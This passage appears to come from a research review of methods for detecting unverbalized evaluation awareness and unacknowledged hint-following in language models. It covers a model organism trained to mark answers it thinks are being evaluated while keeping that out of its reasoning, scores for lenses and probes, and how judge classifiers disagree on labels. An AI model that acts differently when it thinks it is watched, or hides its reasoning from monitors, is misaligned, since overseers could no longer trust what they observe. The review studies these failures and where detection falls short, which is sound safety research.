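Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested the J-lens on the hidden states of the model that wrote the reasoning. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail experiment, but may not write this down. To label this recognition, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it thought it was being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The model's use of the symbol depends on what it believes about its situation. On a set of harmful requests,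 the symbol appeared in 5 per cent of answers normally, in 94 per cent when the prompt said this was an evaluation, and in none when the prompt said it wasn't.

They fitted the J-lens to the original model, so that it couldn't learn what § meant, and added up the probability it gave to lists of words about evaluation and deployment. They tried 22 such readouts. The best used an extended list, subtracted deployment words from evaluation words, and worked just before the reasoning began:

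| Test set | Extended word list (AUROC) | Anthropic's original list (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (ordinary user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 |

The best of ten probes had a median of 0.661, and a model trained to answer questions about hidden states reached 0.632. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is reliable yet, which seems right. The 0.717 is also the best of many attempts on the same data, and an auditor who had to choose a word list in advance might have gotten 0.531. On BBH, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, far better than the lens did.

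The symbol has limits as a label. It appears mostly when a prompt looks like a test question, and slightly less often when the original model would have remarked on the intent behind a request. Both cues are conspicuous, so a detector that struggles with them is unlikely to do better on subtler ones.

A reader describes a smaller test, of whether the J-lens can detect when a model follows a hint without saying so, in a comment under *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the LessWrong version of Nanda's commentary. The result deserves little weight because it is one person's summary of one experiment. The commenter set a criterion for success, then applied a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to a model with known cases of this behavior. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data and word counts scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the criterion required. On control prompts without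 a hint, the lens scored 0.591. The commenter calls this chance, but the reported interval, 0.532 to 0.659, is entirely above 0.5, so the lens may have been detecting something unrelated to the hint. Nanda thinks the J-lens is better at suggesting hypotheses about a model than at confirming them.

### Labels that change with the judge

A detector that avoided all these shortcuts could still only be as informative as its labels. As the section on hints described, Young found in March 2026 that three automatic classifiers gave different acknowledgement rates for the same traces. The classifiers also ranked the models differently, so their disagreement isn't just a matter of some being stricter than others. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 models under the classifier that combines text patterns with a panel of judges, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third.

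Young's counts imply that a detector that reproduced the panel's labels perfectly would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.62 against Sonnet's labels. It would be right on 90 per cent of the traces Sonnet labels faithful but only 34 per cent of those it labels unfaithful. On hints where a person suggests the answer, its balanced accuracy would be 0.53, close to chance, because the panel labels 883 traces faithful that Sonnet does not, while the reverse is true of only 2. The few hundredths that separate VERITAS from its competitors on some datasets are small by comparison.

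The same problem limits what a high score can prove. If a detector agrees with the labels on a share $b$ of traces, and the labels agree with the truth on a share $a$, then the detector agrees with the truth on somewhere between

$$a + b - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - |a - b|$$

of them. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.75$, that is anywhere from 55 to 95 per cent. Improving the detector until $b = 1$ only brings its agreement with the truth to $a$, and for labels that come from reading text, nobody knows what $a$ is, however closely the annotators agree with each other.

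Labels from repeated runs, like those of Ivanova and colleagues, establish whether the hint changed the answer without needing a judge. A judge still has to decide whether the text acknowledges that it did. This is easy when the trace never mentions the professor, but Young's classifiers disagree about traces that mention the professor and then claim to have reached the same answer independently.
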